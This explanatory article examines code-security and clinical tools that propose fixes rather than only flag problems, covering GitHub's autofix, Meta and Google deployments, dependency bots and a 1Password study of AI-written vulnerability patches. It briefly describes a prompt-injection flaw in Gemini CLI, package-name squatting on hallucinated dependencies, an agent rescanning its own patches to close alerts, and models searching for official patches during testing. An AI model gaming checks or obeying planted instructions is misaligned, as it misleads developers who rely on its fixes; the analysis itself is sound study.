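# Risks when safety tools propose fixes as well as flag problems

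## What changes when a safety tool also proposes a fix?

Safety tools detect hazards and alert someone who can act. Examples include smoke alarms, drug-interaction warnings and programs that search source code for security holes. A flag is a report that a problem exists, with or without a diagnosis of its cause. Some tools also suggest a fix, a specific remedy that a person may accept, edit or reject. Prescribing software may offer a corrected dose, an airliner's collision-avoidance system gives the pilot an instruction to climb or descend, and many code scanners now supply a patch when they report a vulnerability. The difference between a flag and a fix is easy to see in code, because both are text that anyone can read.

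### One vulnerability, with and without a patch

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. An SQL injection vulnerability arises when a program pastes a user's text straight into such a query:

```python
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` into the search box makes the condition true for every row, so the database returns the whole customer table.

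Static analysis, which searches source code for defects without running the program, can find this pattern. In a Copilot Academy training exercise, developers look for an alert titled "Database query built from user-controlled sources". GitHub's *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI* (2024) describes such alerts as marking the line that builds the query and tracing one or more paths by which untrusted data can reach it. Given only this information, the developer has to work out whether the path is real (an earlier function may already reject dangerous input), how much it matters, which fix suits the program and where to put it, and then write the fix.

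Now suppose the same alert arrives with a patch:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = %s"
cursor.execute(query, (name,))
```

The `%s` is a placeholder, so the name now reaches the database as data and can no longer change the command. This is the standard fix, but the developer still has to judge the patch. They must check that it closes every path to the query, not only the one in the alert, that the search still finds the same customers, and that the placeholder suits the database driver. (Python's SQLite driver expects a question mark and would reject this one.) A different patch might delete every apostrophe from the input, which would stop this particular attack but also make it impossible to look up anyone called O'Brien. A developer could write that bad line unaided, but they would have had to think about what the input contains, while someone who accepts it from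 a tool may not have. A patch also presupposes that the alert was right, so it is easy to skip checking whether there was anything to fix.

### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave human-factors researchers a standard way to describe this shift. Their paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sets out a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The model divides a task into four stages, any of which a machine can take over.

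| Stage | In code security | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A scanner reads the code and picks out where outside data enter | A monitor draws attention to abnormal symptoms |
| Analysing it | The scanner concludes that outside data reach a query unfiltered | Software combines the symptoms into a diagnosis |
| Selecting an action | An autofix tool proposes a patch | Software recommends a treatment |
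| Carrying it out | The system merges the patch with no one's approval | An infusion pump delivers the drug |

A flag can belong to either of the first two stages. A bare alarm about a patient's heart rate belongs to the first, while a code-scanning alert that traces the path of the data belongs to the second because it gives a diagnosis. Suggested fixes belong to the third stage and automatically applied fixes to the fourth.

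Automation also comes in degrees within a stage. When selecting an action, a machine might list several options, recommend one, or go ahead unless a person vetoes it. One stage can also be automated without the next. For example, a physician can take a computer's diagnosis and choose the treatment without its help. A safety tool moves from analysis to action selection when it suggests a fix as well as flagging a problem. Experiments comparing the stages suggest that automation's drawbacks for its users are most likely to appear at this step.

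### From alert to patch in GitHub's autofix

An autofix feature attaches a suggested code change to a static-analysis alert. GitHub, a service where developers store and review code, announced one in November 2023 and now calls it Copilot Autofix. It works inside pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the main code.

The process starts with CodeQL, GitHub's static-analysis engine, which runs queries against a codebase as though it were a database. When a query for a known type of vulnerability finds a match, GitHub annotates the pull request with an alert.

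Software then assembles a prompt for a large language model. GitHub's *What is an Application Card?* lists the contents: the alert data, short snippets of code around where the untrusted data enters, where it does damage and the locations in between, roughly the first ten lines of each file involved, and the help text for the query. GitHub's engineers acknowledged in 2024 that other parts of the codebase, such as the test suite, might need edits too, but prompt length forced them to concentrate on the most likely places. They also barred the model from editing any code outside the prompt, to prevent fabrications. Because the prompt omits most of the codebase, the model can't account for a function elsewhere that relies on the old behaviour.

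The model returns a plain-language explanation, the code edits, and a list of any outside packages the fix requires. The engineers considered asking for the edits as a standard patch file, but in their experiments the model often got the line numbers wrong. Blocks of code labelled "before" and "after" worked better.

Conventional software then matches each "before" block to the real file, allowing for small errors in indentation or punctuation, and checks for syntax errors, unresolved names and mismatched types. For a new package, GitHub confirms that the public registry lists it and searches for known vulnerabilities. Even so, the application card warns that the tool may suggest fabricated dependencies "published under statistically probable names". An attacker can guess a package name that a model is likely to invent and register it, and the package will then pass the registry check.

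A suggestion that gets this far appears next to the alert, and the developer can commit it, edit it or dismiss it. Committing it triggers a new scan, and the alert closes if the scan no longer finds the problem. GitHub told users in *Now available for free on all public repositories* (2024) that it is "ultimately up to you" whether to accept a suggestion.

### The agentic version

That original design gives the model a fixed set of context and one attempt at a fix. In October 2025, GitHub began letting developers generate a suggestion this way and then assign the alert to its coding agent, a model that can call tools and work through a task in several steps (GitHub, 2025). The agentic version itself entered public preview on 10 July 2026, according to *GitHub's Security Autofix Agent Now Remembers What It Fixed* (Smith, 2026).

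GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* describes what happens when a developer assigns an alert to Copilot. The agent explores relevant files across the codebase, writes a fix and reruns CodeQL, trying again if the alert is still there. It then opens a draft pull request, usually within two to four minutes, with a summary of the fix, the reason it closes the alert and the validation steps. The developer can ask for changes by commenting. One pull request may cover several alerts.

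The agent can find a distant function that relies on the old behaviour, and the rescan now comes before the human decision instead of after it. Both are improvements. They also mean that the reviewer receives a finished fix, with a justification and a passed check attached, which may change files the reviewer has never opened. Even as a test of whether the alert is resolved, the rescan has gaps. GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* notes that the agent reruns only the default queries, so it cannot confirm a fix for an alert that came from a customer's own queries or from the extended security set.

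In the four-stage model, the agent has moved partway into the last stage. It writes the change and opens the pull request, but a person still decides whether to merge it.

Since 25 September 2026, customers have been able to let the agent store the pattern of each fix and consult it when handling later alerts. Copilot's code review can draw on the same store. Smith explains that the system checks a stored pattern against the code it cites before using it, and deletes patterns that go unused for 28 days. This guards against stale patterns but would not obviously catch one that was wrong from the start, since the code it cites would still be there. Agentic autofix became generally available in October (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Brings AI Security Scanning to Pull Requests CodeQL Can’t Cover*). The same month, *Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies* (Jiang, 2026) announced the agentic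 design for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's other development platform, where it also proposes updates to vulnerable outside packages.

### Test-guided repair, and three words for a fix

Autofix is a recent form of automated program repair, in which software generates patches for defects, usually guided by tests. In *Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury (2019) define the problem as finding a small modification to a buggy program P that makes it pass every test in a suite T, at least one of which P fails. The failing tests represent the bug, and the passing tests represent behaviour that the patch should preserve.

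Most repair techniques begin with fault localisation, which ranks places in the code by how likely they are to contain the bug. "Heuristic" tools then generate candidate edits at those places and run the tests on each until one passes. GenProg, an early example, generates patches by a process modelled on evolution and scores each by the number of tests it passes.

Le Goues and colleagues illustrate all this with a function that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides:

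```c
if (a <= 0 || b <= 0 || c <= 0) return INVALID;
if (a == b && b == c)           return EQUILATERAL;
if (a == b || b != c)           return ISOSCELES;  // bug
return SCALENE;
```

Their suite has six tests. The code wrongly calls a triangle with sides 3, 2, 2 scalene and one with sides 2, 3, 4 isosceles. (The article's table also marks 2, 3, 2 as a failure, but the printed code gets that one right.) Two of the tests return before they reach the faulty line. The other four say what the repaired condition has to do. It must be true of the three isosceles triangles in the suite, which have two sides of length 2 and one of length 3 in each possible order, and false of the triangle with sides 2, 3, 4. "Constraint-based" repair tools turn such requirements into a logical formula and solve for the condition directly, where heuristic tools arrive by trial and error. Either way, those four requirements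 are all that the tests reveal about the faulty line. Here are two conditions that meet them:

```c
a == b || b == c || a == c    // correct
a >= b || a == c              // overfitting
```

The first matches the definition of isosceles. The second passes all six tests but wrongly labels a triangle with sides 4, 3, 2 isosceles and one with sides 2, 3, 3 scalene. The second is also shorter, which is a problem because developers tend to prefer small patches and some repair tools look for the smallest.

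A plausible fix passes every check available when it was made, even if it is wrong, so both conditions are plausible fixes. A correct fix removes the problem and preserves the intended behaviour. An overfitting fix is plausible but fails the intended behaviour in some case the checks don't cover. The two lines of code above look identical on a test report, and telling them apart requires knowledge that the tests do not contain.

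In the extreme case, a repair tool could overfit by hard-coding the expected answer to each test. More commonly, according to Le Goues and colleagues, the patch disables or deletes functionality that the tests barely cover. They attribute the problem to weak specifications, because a full formal statement of what a program should do rarely exists and tools rely on a test suite instead. Repair tools can also fix serious bugs correctly. One produced a patch for Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, that was functionally equivalent to the developers' own.

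GitHub tests autofix on more than 2,300 alerts. It applies each suggestion unedited and checks whether the alert is gone, whether new alerts or syntax errors appear, and whether any test result changes. A suggestion that passes all four checks is a plausible fix in the same sense. GitHub's staff also spot-check many of the successes by hand, which would be unnecessary if plausible fixes were certain to be correct.

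### Three risks

Many developers have little training in secure coding, and proposed fixes give them somewhere to start. But they carry three risks, all of which GitHub mentions in its application card.

One change is that the tool can make new kinds of errors. The card warns that a fix may leave the vulnerability in place, close only part of it, open a new one or change what the program does. It also says that the system has "no understanding of the programmer's intent". A flag without a fix can also be wrong, but it does not alter the code.

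Another risk is unchecked acceptance. The card warns against overreliance, which it attributes mainly to mistakes being hard to detect, and tells developers to evaluate every suggestion. Yet it recommends the tool especially to people with limited security training, who are the least able to evaluate its suggestions. Some of them will rubber-stamp fixes, approving them without any check that could have led them to reject them.

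The last is shifted responsibility. When a tool only flags a problem and the developer repairs it badly, the bad repair is the developer's own work. When the tool also suggests the fix, a vendor's model writes the change, one person accepts it and perhaps a colleague approves the merge. The vendors assign the decision to the customer. GitHub requires a developer to explicitly review and accept the fix, and Jiang writes that "your team keeps the final decision on what to merge". That settles who approves the change, but not who should answer for a flaw that the vendor's model wrote and the reviewer had little chance of spotting.

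## Do suggested fixes get more problems fixed?

People often don't act on the problems a tool flags. Facebook once gave developers the warnings from Infer, its static-analysis tool, as a list of assigned issues, and they fixed almost none. When the company posted the warnings as comments during code review instead, developers fixed 70% of them, according to an internal study that *InferFix* (2023) cites. Neither version included a suggested fix, so the improvement came from where the warnings appeared. To measure what a suggested fix adds, researchers would have to compare it with a bare warning shown to the same kind of developer at the same moment, and few have done so. The available evidence points to a real but fairly modest increase in the number of problems fixed. It also points to a larger gain in speed, though that finding is less trustworthy.

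### GitHub's figures for autofix

The most widely quoted numbers come from GitHub. At the start of the public beta in March 2024, GitHub's *Found means fixed* (2024) put the share of vulnerabilities that autofix could remediate "with little or no editing" at more than two-thirds. A second post with the same main title, GitHub's *Found means fixed*, marked the general release later that year and gave median times from detection to fix for May to July 2024. (Cross-site scripting, in the second row, lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser.)

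| Type of alert | Developer committed the autofix | Developer fixed it manually | GitHub's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 28 minutes | 1.5 hours | 3 times faster |
| Cross-site scripting | 22 minutes | Almost 3 hours | 7 times faster |
| SQL injection | 18 minutes | 3.7 hours | 12 times faster |

The first column of times covers only alerts where the developer committed the suggestion. Developers are most likely to commit it when the problem is simple and the patch looks right. If the patch looks wrong, they write their own, and the alert presumably counts as a manual fix. That would move the hard cases into the manual column, and autofix would look faster even if it saved nobody any time. In a shorter announcement of the same release, GitHub described the fast group as vulnerabilities "with a fix suggestion". That would be a fairer comparison, because it would include suggestions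 that developers rejected, but the detailed post describes only committed fixes. Neither announcement gives the share of alerts that developers fixed at all.

More recent figures show a smaller speedup. GitHub reported in early 2026 that Autofix had fixed more than 460,000 alerts during 2025, taking 0.66 hours on average, compared with 1.29 hours without it. That is about twice as fast rather than three times, but the two years are hard to compare. The 2024 figures are medians and the 2025 figures are averages. A few long-neglected alerts normally pull an average well above the median, yet the 2025 average without Autofix is lower than the 2024 median for manual fixes, so GitHub was probably measuring a different mix of alerts. GitHub has also changed how it counts. In *More accurate Copilot Autofix usage metrics on security overview* (2025), it announced a new way of calculating how much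 of a suggestion went into the final fix, and applied it to past data. Three months later, its dashboards began to cover all protected branches instead of only the default one, and GitHub told customers in *CodeQL pull requests insights on security overview now cover all protected branches* (2026) that their historical numbers might rise.

A sample dashboard in GitHub's *Mean time to remediate metric for CodeQL pull request alerts* (2025) shows a much smaller gap, with a mean of 15.6 hours with autofix and 17.4 without. GitHub doesn't say whose data this is or whether it is real, so it is weak evidence.

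It also matters which alerts get a suggestion. GitHub's *Copilot Autofix is available for more code scanning alerts* (February 2025) described an effort to improve coverage for a group of alerts that made up 29% of all CodeQL alerts. Suggestions for that group rose by 270%, but the total number of alerts with a suggestion rose by only 8%. If the whole increase came from that group, it had previously received about 3% of all suggestions (2.7 times its old number equals 8% of the old total), and it received only about a tenth afterwards. The 2024 timings therefore included few of these alerts. If they were harder to fix than the rest, which seems likely, the comparison overstated autofix's benefit even more.

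### Getafix and SapFix at Facebook

Facebook tried suggested fixes years before large language models made them common. *Getafix* (Bader, Scott and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that learns patterns from developers' past fixes and applies them to new warnings. The company first used it for null dereferences, where a program tries to use a value that may not exist. Getafix picked its best candidate fix, reran Infer (the analyzer that had raised the warning), and showed the developer the fix only if the warning had disappeared.

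Over three months, developers addressed about 250 warnings that came with a suggestion, and accepted 106 of the suggestions (42%) unchanged. In about 9% of cases they wrote something equivalent. In 10% they deleted the code, and in another 10% they added an assertion, a line that makes the analyser treat the value as never null. Facebook had kept assertions out of the suggestions to avoid encouraging people to silence warnings. The 42% is a share of the warnings that developers addressed, so it leaves out any that they ignored.

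A more useful result comes from two other types of warning, both about values that the code had not declared as possibly null. Showing a fix beside the warning raised the fix rate by 4% for one type and 12% for the other, or about 80 extra fixed warnings a month in total. Developers also resolved one of the types about twice as fast. This is close to a direct comparison between a flag alone and a flag with a fix, and it counts problems resolved as well as time. Bader and colleagues do not explain how they chose the warnings shown without a fix, or whether the increases are percentages or percentage points. Either way, the increases are small compared with the rise from almost zero to 70% that came from moving warnings into code review.

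SapFix, another Facebook tool, wrote patches for crashes that the company's automated testing had found. Developers judged 48% of its patches correct but edited half of those by hand, so only about a quarter were usable as written. A nearly right patch can still save work, but SapFix's results don't show whether developers would have fixed the same crashes just as quickly from a clear crash report.

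### Two recent deployments, and a randomised trial

Facebook's parent company, Meta, later tested suggested fixes in its code reviews. When a human reviewer flags a problem in a comment, an AI system called MetaMateCR proposes a patch to address it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) compared reviews that were randomly assigned to have these patches or not.

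In the first trial, from October to November 2024, the patches slowed reviews. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at them. Reviewers said they felt obliged to vet any AI patch attached to their comments before approving the change. For the second trial, the team collapsed the patches on reviewers' screens but left them visible to the author, who would have to make the fix anyway. The slowdown disappeared, and authors kept accepting roughly a fifth of the patches they saw. Newer models, fine-tuned on Meta's code, later raised that share to about 29%.

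The trials were designed to detect harm, and did so, but they did not test whether more of the reviewers' comments led to a fix. They measured the total time from publishing a change to closing it, which includes the time authors spend on fixes. This time did not fall significantly in either trial, though a small saving could easily have gone undetected because authors accepted patches for only about a tenth of the comments that called for a code change. Still, the randomised evidence does not support the threefold speed-ups found by comparing self-selected groups.

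Google's FlowAgent works on a much larger scale. When a proposed change fails its tests, the agent tries to repair it before the developer has moved on to something else. Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Developers in the Flow*, give counts for every step since the company-wide launch in October 2025:

| Step | Code changes | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Tests failed | 2,567,829 | |
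| FlowAgent attempted a repair | 781,874 | 30% |
| It found a fix that passed the tests | 421,818 | 54% |
| Google posted the fix | 295,508 | 70% |
| A developer previewed it | 65,069 | 22% |
| A developer applied it | 28,554 | 44% |

An "acceptance rate" could accurately be reported as 44% of the fixes that developers previewed, 10% of those posted, or 1% of all changes with failing tests. Many of the failing changes never get a suggested fix because Google filters out cases such as very large changes, unreliable tests and code that doesn't compile. This is another reason the suggestions go to easier problems.

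Much of the later loss happens because fixes arrive too late. The agent takes a median of about 10 minutes to produce a fix, but a quarter of developers start editing again within 7 minutes of a failure. Google discarded 30% of the successful fixes because the developer had already edited or submitted the code. Some of the fixes that developers previewed and rejected were wrong, and others were not quite what the developer wanted. Some developers retyped a correct fix by hand, perhaps because they didn't know they could apply it with a click. One of the nine developers whom Ziftci and colleagues interviewed had spent a long time tracing a fault across several layers of code before noticing that the agent had found the right answer.

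The count of applied fixes misses some of the help that FlowAgent gave, and it includes fixes that developers would have made themselves a few minutes later. Without a control group, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

### Automated dependency updates

Most software relies on outside packages, or dependencies, and when one has a vulnerability, the fix is usually to install a newer version. Bots can propose the update as a pull request. GitHub's Dependabot is the best known, and because it works in public repositories, researchers can study it without GitHub's help.

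The closest comparison between a flag and a fix involves an older bot, Greenkeeper. Mirhosseini and Parnin (2017), in *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, studied 7,470 JavaScript projects. Some used Greenkeeper, which opened a pull request for each new version of a dependency. Others displayed a badge that turned red when a dependency was out of date, and a third set used neither. Projects with the badge upgraded 1.4 times as often as those with no tool, and projects with pull requests upgraded 1.6 times as often. On those numbers, most of the gain came with the flag alone, and the ready-made fix added about 14% to the upgrade rate. However, the projects had chosen their own tools, and a team that installs an update bot may already care more about updates.

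The developers merged only 32% of Greenkeeper's requests. In a survey, they worried most that an update would break something, that they couldn't tell what it would change, and that adapting their code would take too much work. They had reason to worry, since 24% of the automatic builds failed after a version change. Some teams merged an update and then reversed it two or three days later. The volume of notifications was also a problem. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that Rombaut and colleagues later found that a large share of Greenkeeper's notifications took up developers' attention without a matching benefit.

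Security updates are merged more often. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel et al., 2021) found that about 65% were merged, and *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) found 75% in a different set of projects. A vulnerability may be fixed even if the request is never merged. The 2022 study examined ten requests that had closed without a merge after some activity from developers. Dependabot had closed nine of them as obsolete, because a newer version had come out or someone had already upgraded manually. The sample is very small, but it shows why the merged share is a poor measure of how many projects stay exposed.

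Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, avoided this difficulty by starting from the upgrade rather than the request. They traced 1,677 cases in which a Java project had installed, by any route, a release that fixed a known vulnerability. Where Dependabot was set to propose every new version, the median time from release to installation was 10.4 days. The median was 73.2 days where the project showed signs of using only Dependabot's security updates, and 110.6 days where there was no sign of Dependabot.

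The gap between the two Dependabot modes arises partly because a version update can appear as soon as the new release does, while a security update has to wait until someone publishes the vulnerability. Well-maintained projects may also be more likely to turn on version updates. Oddly, the quickest route usually involves a fix with no flag. Of 69 bot-written requests that Hasan and colleagues examined, only 7 mentioned the vulnerability. Developers were fixing vulnerabilities through routine maintenance, often without being told about them.

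The same study suggests that earlier work overstated how fast projects respond. About 42% of the upgrades had no linked pull request or issue, so anyone counting bot requests would miss them. In the sample that Hasan and colleagues read, the median time from release to adoption was 9 days for bot-written updates and 89 days for developers' own. Counting only bot requests therefore captures mainly the fastest upgrades. Hasan and colleagues could observe an upgrade in only 1,677 of 44,450 cases where a project had been exposed, so their delay figures cover only projects that eventually upgraded. Even with version updates switched on, 31% of the upgrades came more than 90 days late.

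### Recommendations in medicine

Doctors have used computerised decision support for decades, and many randomised trials have tested it. Kawamoto and colleagues reviewed 70 of these trials in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (2005) and found that the systems significantly improved practice in 68% of them. One feature that separated the successes from the failures was giving a recommendation rather than just an assessment. For example, a system might recommend prescribing an antidepressant instead of only reporting that the patient is depressed.

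That finding supports suggested fixes, but less firmly than if the trials had tested recommendations directly. Each trial compared a system with ordinary care, so the link with recommendations comes from comparing different trials, whose systems also differed in many other ways. Successful systems also tended to deliver advice automatically, as part of the clinician's normal work, and at the time and place of the decision. As with Infer's warnings, the way advice is delivered may matter as much as its content.

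Later reviews have been more cautious. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov and colleagues, 2013) analysed 162 randomised trials and found that advice built into electronic charts or ordering screens was less likely to succeed than advice delivered in other ways. Trials run by a system's own developers were also more likely to report a benefit than trials run by outsiders. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan and colleagues, 2020) pooled 108 controlled studies and found that decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of about 6 percentage points. That gain is worth having in a large health service, but the figure is for decision support in general, so it does not isolate the effect of recommending an action.

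### Accepted, closed and fixed

Apart from the work on dependency bots, nearly all the software figures come from companies measuring tools they built. Roshanov and colleagues' finding about developer-run trials is a reason to discount these figures somewhat, even if the companies acted in good faith. A company chooses which alerts to include and when to start timing, and it is more likely to publish good results than unimpressive ones.

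Acceptance is also a weak measure of quality. *DR.FIX* (2025), on a tool that Uber uses to repair bugs in concurrent programs, treats the share of patches developers accept as a proxy for how good the patches are. That works only if developers look for bad patches and can recognise them. If they approve patches without checking them, the code gets worse while the rising acceptance rate would make the tool look successful.

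Closed alerts have a similar weakness. The scanner may stop finding the problem because the code is now safe, or because the patch has rearranged the code in a way the scanner can't follow. This is a bigger problem when the tool can rescan its own patches, as GitHub's agentic autofix does. Rescanning should weed out many useless patches, but a closed alert is then weaker evidence that the remaining patches work, because the agent has been trying to close it.

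No independent controlled trial of GitHub's autofix appears to exist, though one would not be hard to design. GitHub could hide the suggestion for a random half of the alerts that have one ready. Outside researchers would follow both halves for several months and test the merged code for the original flaw and for new ones, without knowing which developers had seen a suggestion. They would also need to count the alerts that nobody fixed. Meta has shown that a large company can randomise suggested fixes among working engineers, and it found a drawback for reviewers that acceptance rates alone would not have revealed.

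## How often are suggested fixes wrong, and in what ways?

Researchers who test AI-written patches on real vulnerabilities report success rates from 23% to 84%. Part of that spread comes from newer models, but a lot of it comes from differences between the tests, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appears in studies at both ends of the range. The kinds of failure vary less between studies. Most bad patches leave some of the original vulnerability open, fewer break something that used to work, and only a few add a new vulnerability.

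### Four kinds of wrong fix

Take again a web page that finds customers by pasting a user's text into an SQL query, and suppose that an export page runs the same query. A patch can repair one and miss the other:

```python
def search(name):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = %s", (name,))

def export(name):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")  # still open
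```

Here the flaw remains. If the scanner had flagged only the search page, its alert would close, but an attacker could still exploit the flaw through the export page.

A patch can also block only the known exploit. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes coding agents doing this when they repaired applications built around language models. One flaw was in LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data. It ran model-written SQL directly on an SQLite database, so a malicious `ATTACH DATABASE` command could create files of the attacker's choosing. Many of the agents' patches worked on the surface of the text, for instance by looking for keywords. Reduced to two lines, such a patch might read:

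```python
if "ATTACH DATABASE" in sql.upper():
    raise ValueError("command not allowed")
```

SQLite treats the word `DATABASE` as optional. The command `ATTACH 'x.db' AS x` does the same thing and gets past the filter.

Some patches close the hole and break legitimate behaviour:

```python
if not name.isalpha():
    abort(400)
```

An attack on the customer search needs a quotation mark, and this line rejects anything that isn't a letter. It also rejects Anne-Marie.

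Finally, a patch can introduce a new flaw, even when the original bug had nothing to do with security. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) found an example in Django, a Python web framework. Form validation was crashing because a sorting instruction had ended up in the wrong part of an SQL query. Django's developers removed the instruction before building the query. OpenHands, an AI coding agent, bypassed the layer that Django uses to write SQL safely and assembled the query as text:

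```python
conditions.append(f"{qn(field_name)} = %s")
```

The value goes in through a placeholder, but the column name becomes part of the query itself. Sajadi and colleagues judged that anyone who could control the column name could change the query.

### A test of 6,480 patches

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports an unusually detailed test by the password-manager company's research team. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain the design in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They chose six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, all disclosed between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

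| Software | What the flaw allowed |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | An ordinary local user could gain higher privileges |
| Apache ActiveMQ, a message broker | A logged-in attacker could run code on the server |
| Google Chrome on macOS | An attacker could escape the browser's sandbox if the user interacted with a page |
| Exim, a mail server | An attacker could run code without logging in |
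| Spring AI, a Java library for AI applications | An attacker could run code without logging in |
| Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent | Instructions planted in text the agent reads could make it run code |

Each vulnerability had an official patch that served as a reference and touched several files, functions or code paths. The models were GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both with the guardrail settings that their developers offer for security work. They worked under three conditions: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, and free exploration. The nine prompts for each vulnerability differed in tone, instructions and the accuracy of the information. With 20 attempts at each combination of prompt and condition, each model produced 540 patches per vulnerability, or 6,480 in all. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have searched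 for the official patch.

The remaining 6,080 fell into five groups. 1Password reports the last three as a single figure of 53.9%, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks that figure down.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
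| Left the flaw at least partly open | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

Only about one patch in 22 added a vulnerability. Incomplete repairs were more than ten times as common, so the main danger for a security team in these results is a vulnerability that the team wrongly believes is fixed. The changes to program behaviour were often subtle. Some patches altered how the program parsed expressions, and others replaced a list of permitted inputs with a list of forbidden ones or rejected valid input along with malicious input.

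One limitation of these percentages is that AI models did most of the grading. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, and the other model graded it too. The reported rates are averages of the two, and people reviewed disagreements. 1Password has published all the patches, so others can check the grades.

The 6,080 patches cover only six vulnerabilities, and clean-fix rates varied a lot among them. Thousands of attempts give a good estimate of how these two models do on these six problems, but a different six could have produced a very different average. The researchers also picked problems with complicated fixes, so the 26% figure doesn't show how often a tool would correctly repair a routine SQL injection.

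### The Spring AI patches

The Spring AI flaw let text from a user reach an evaluator for SpEL, an expression language in which a string can name Java classes and call their methods. Both models often responded by escaping selected characters in the input. A correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one. In simplified form, the difference looks like this:

```java
String text = "city == '" + input.replace("'", "''") + "'";

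// Escape the input but keep the powerful evaluator
parser.parseExpression(text).getValue(new StandardEvaluationContext(doc));

// Use an evaluator that cannot reach Java classes
parser.parseExpression(text).getValue(
    SimpleEvaluationContext.forReadOnlyDataBinding().withRootObject(doc).build());
```

Escaping stops the known attack if it uses a quotation mark to break out of the quoted text, but the evaluator can still start programs on the server. If another field reaches the evaluator unescaped, or an attacker finds a character that the patch overlooked, the original vulnerability is back. With the restricted evaluator, the same mistake might let someone tamper with a search condition but not run a program.

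More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as complete fixes had this kind of weakness. Complete fixes, with or without side effects, made up 46.1% of all patches, so fewer than 31% of all patches closed every known path without leaving such a weakness. Some fragile patches may work for years because nothing else in the program reaches the dangerous code. But a later change elsewhere could expose that code, and the developer making the change would have no reason to think of an old, closed alert.

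### A bad diagnosis carries into the fix

The 26% average includes prompts with wrong information. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the models received only vetted, correct guidance, and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong about the cause of the flaw or the direction of the fix.

A misleading alert can lead to a wrong fix, because tools that both flag and fix problems normally base the repair on the diagnosis, as GitHub's autofix does. A developer who gets a misleading alert without a suggested fix may waste an hour before discovering, while reading the code, that the problem is elsewhere. If a model generates a fix from the same alert without checking it, the developer gets a patch in the wrong place and an explanation that agrees with the alert.

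Still, better diagnosis would solve only part of the problem. Even with correct guidance, more than two-thirds of the patches were not clean.

### Did the settings hold the models back?

Critics of the study said its constraints may have limited what the tools could do. 1Password had run both models at default effort settings and with cost limits. In an October 2026 update, it acknowledged the criticism, said it had been modelling the constraints a developer might plausibly face, and named stronger verification as the next thing to test.

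The criticism is partly fair. A team that ran the models at maximum effort, with many attempts and thorough tests, would presumably get better results, though the study cannot show how much better. But many developers never change the default settings, so the criticism is a weaker defence of the tools as people use them.

An attempt, including the automated validation, cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a 26% success rate, that is roughly $10 per clean fix, a trivial amount for a serious vulnerability. The expensive part is finding the one clean patch among about four, and the study did not price that. In its response, which 1Password prints, Anthropic also treats verification as the difficult part. It recommends verifying patches by running code instead of inspecting it, and keeping domain experts as the final reviewers for now.

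Stronger models also now exist. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* noted in August that the study had left out two, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why the success rates differ

Two earlier studies found rates close to 26% using very different methods. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested 319 patches that a version of Google's Gemini Flash wrote for 64 known Java vulnerabilities (the paper gives the version as both 2.0 and 3.0). *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with runnable tests for 230 real vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, and tried ten models and three agents on it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites a much higher figure from a later edition of that benchmark.

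| Study | Task | Model and tools | Definition of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, November 2025 | 230 vulnerabilities | Best of 13 models and agents | Passes security and functional tests | 23.0% |
| Al-Maamari, March 2026 | 64 vulnerabilities | Gemini Flash, one prompt, no tools | Compiles and passes security and functional tests | 24.8% |
| PatchEval-Verified, July 2026, cited by Lbath and colleagues | Real vulnerabilities | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Benchmark's own checks | 81–84% |
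| 1Password, 2026 | Six vulnerabilities with complex fixes | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, default settings | Closes all known exploit paths, no wrong change in behaviour | 26.0% |

Models have improved quickly. In late 2025, the best system repaired 53 of the 230 vulnerabilities, and all the models and agents combined repaired only 98. By mid-2026, single models were fixing more than 80% of those in the benchmark's later edition. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, reached 80%. The later edition may be easier, which could explain part of the rise, but hardly all of it.

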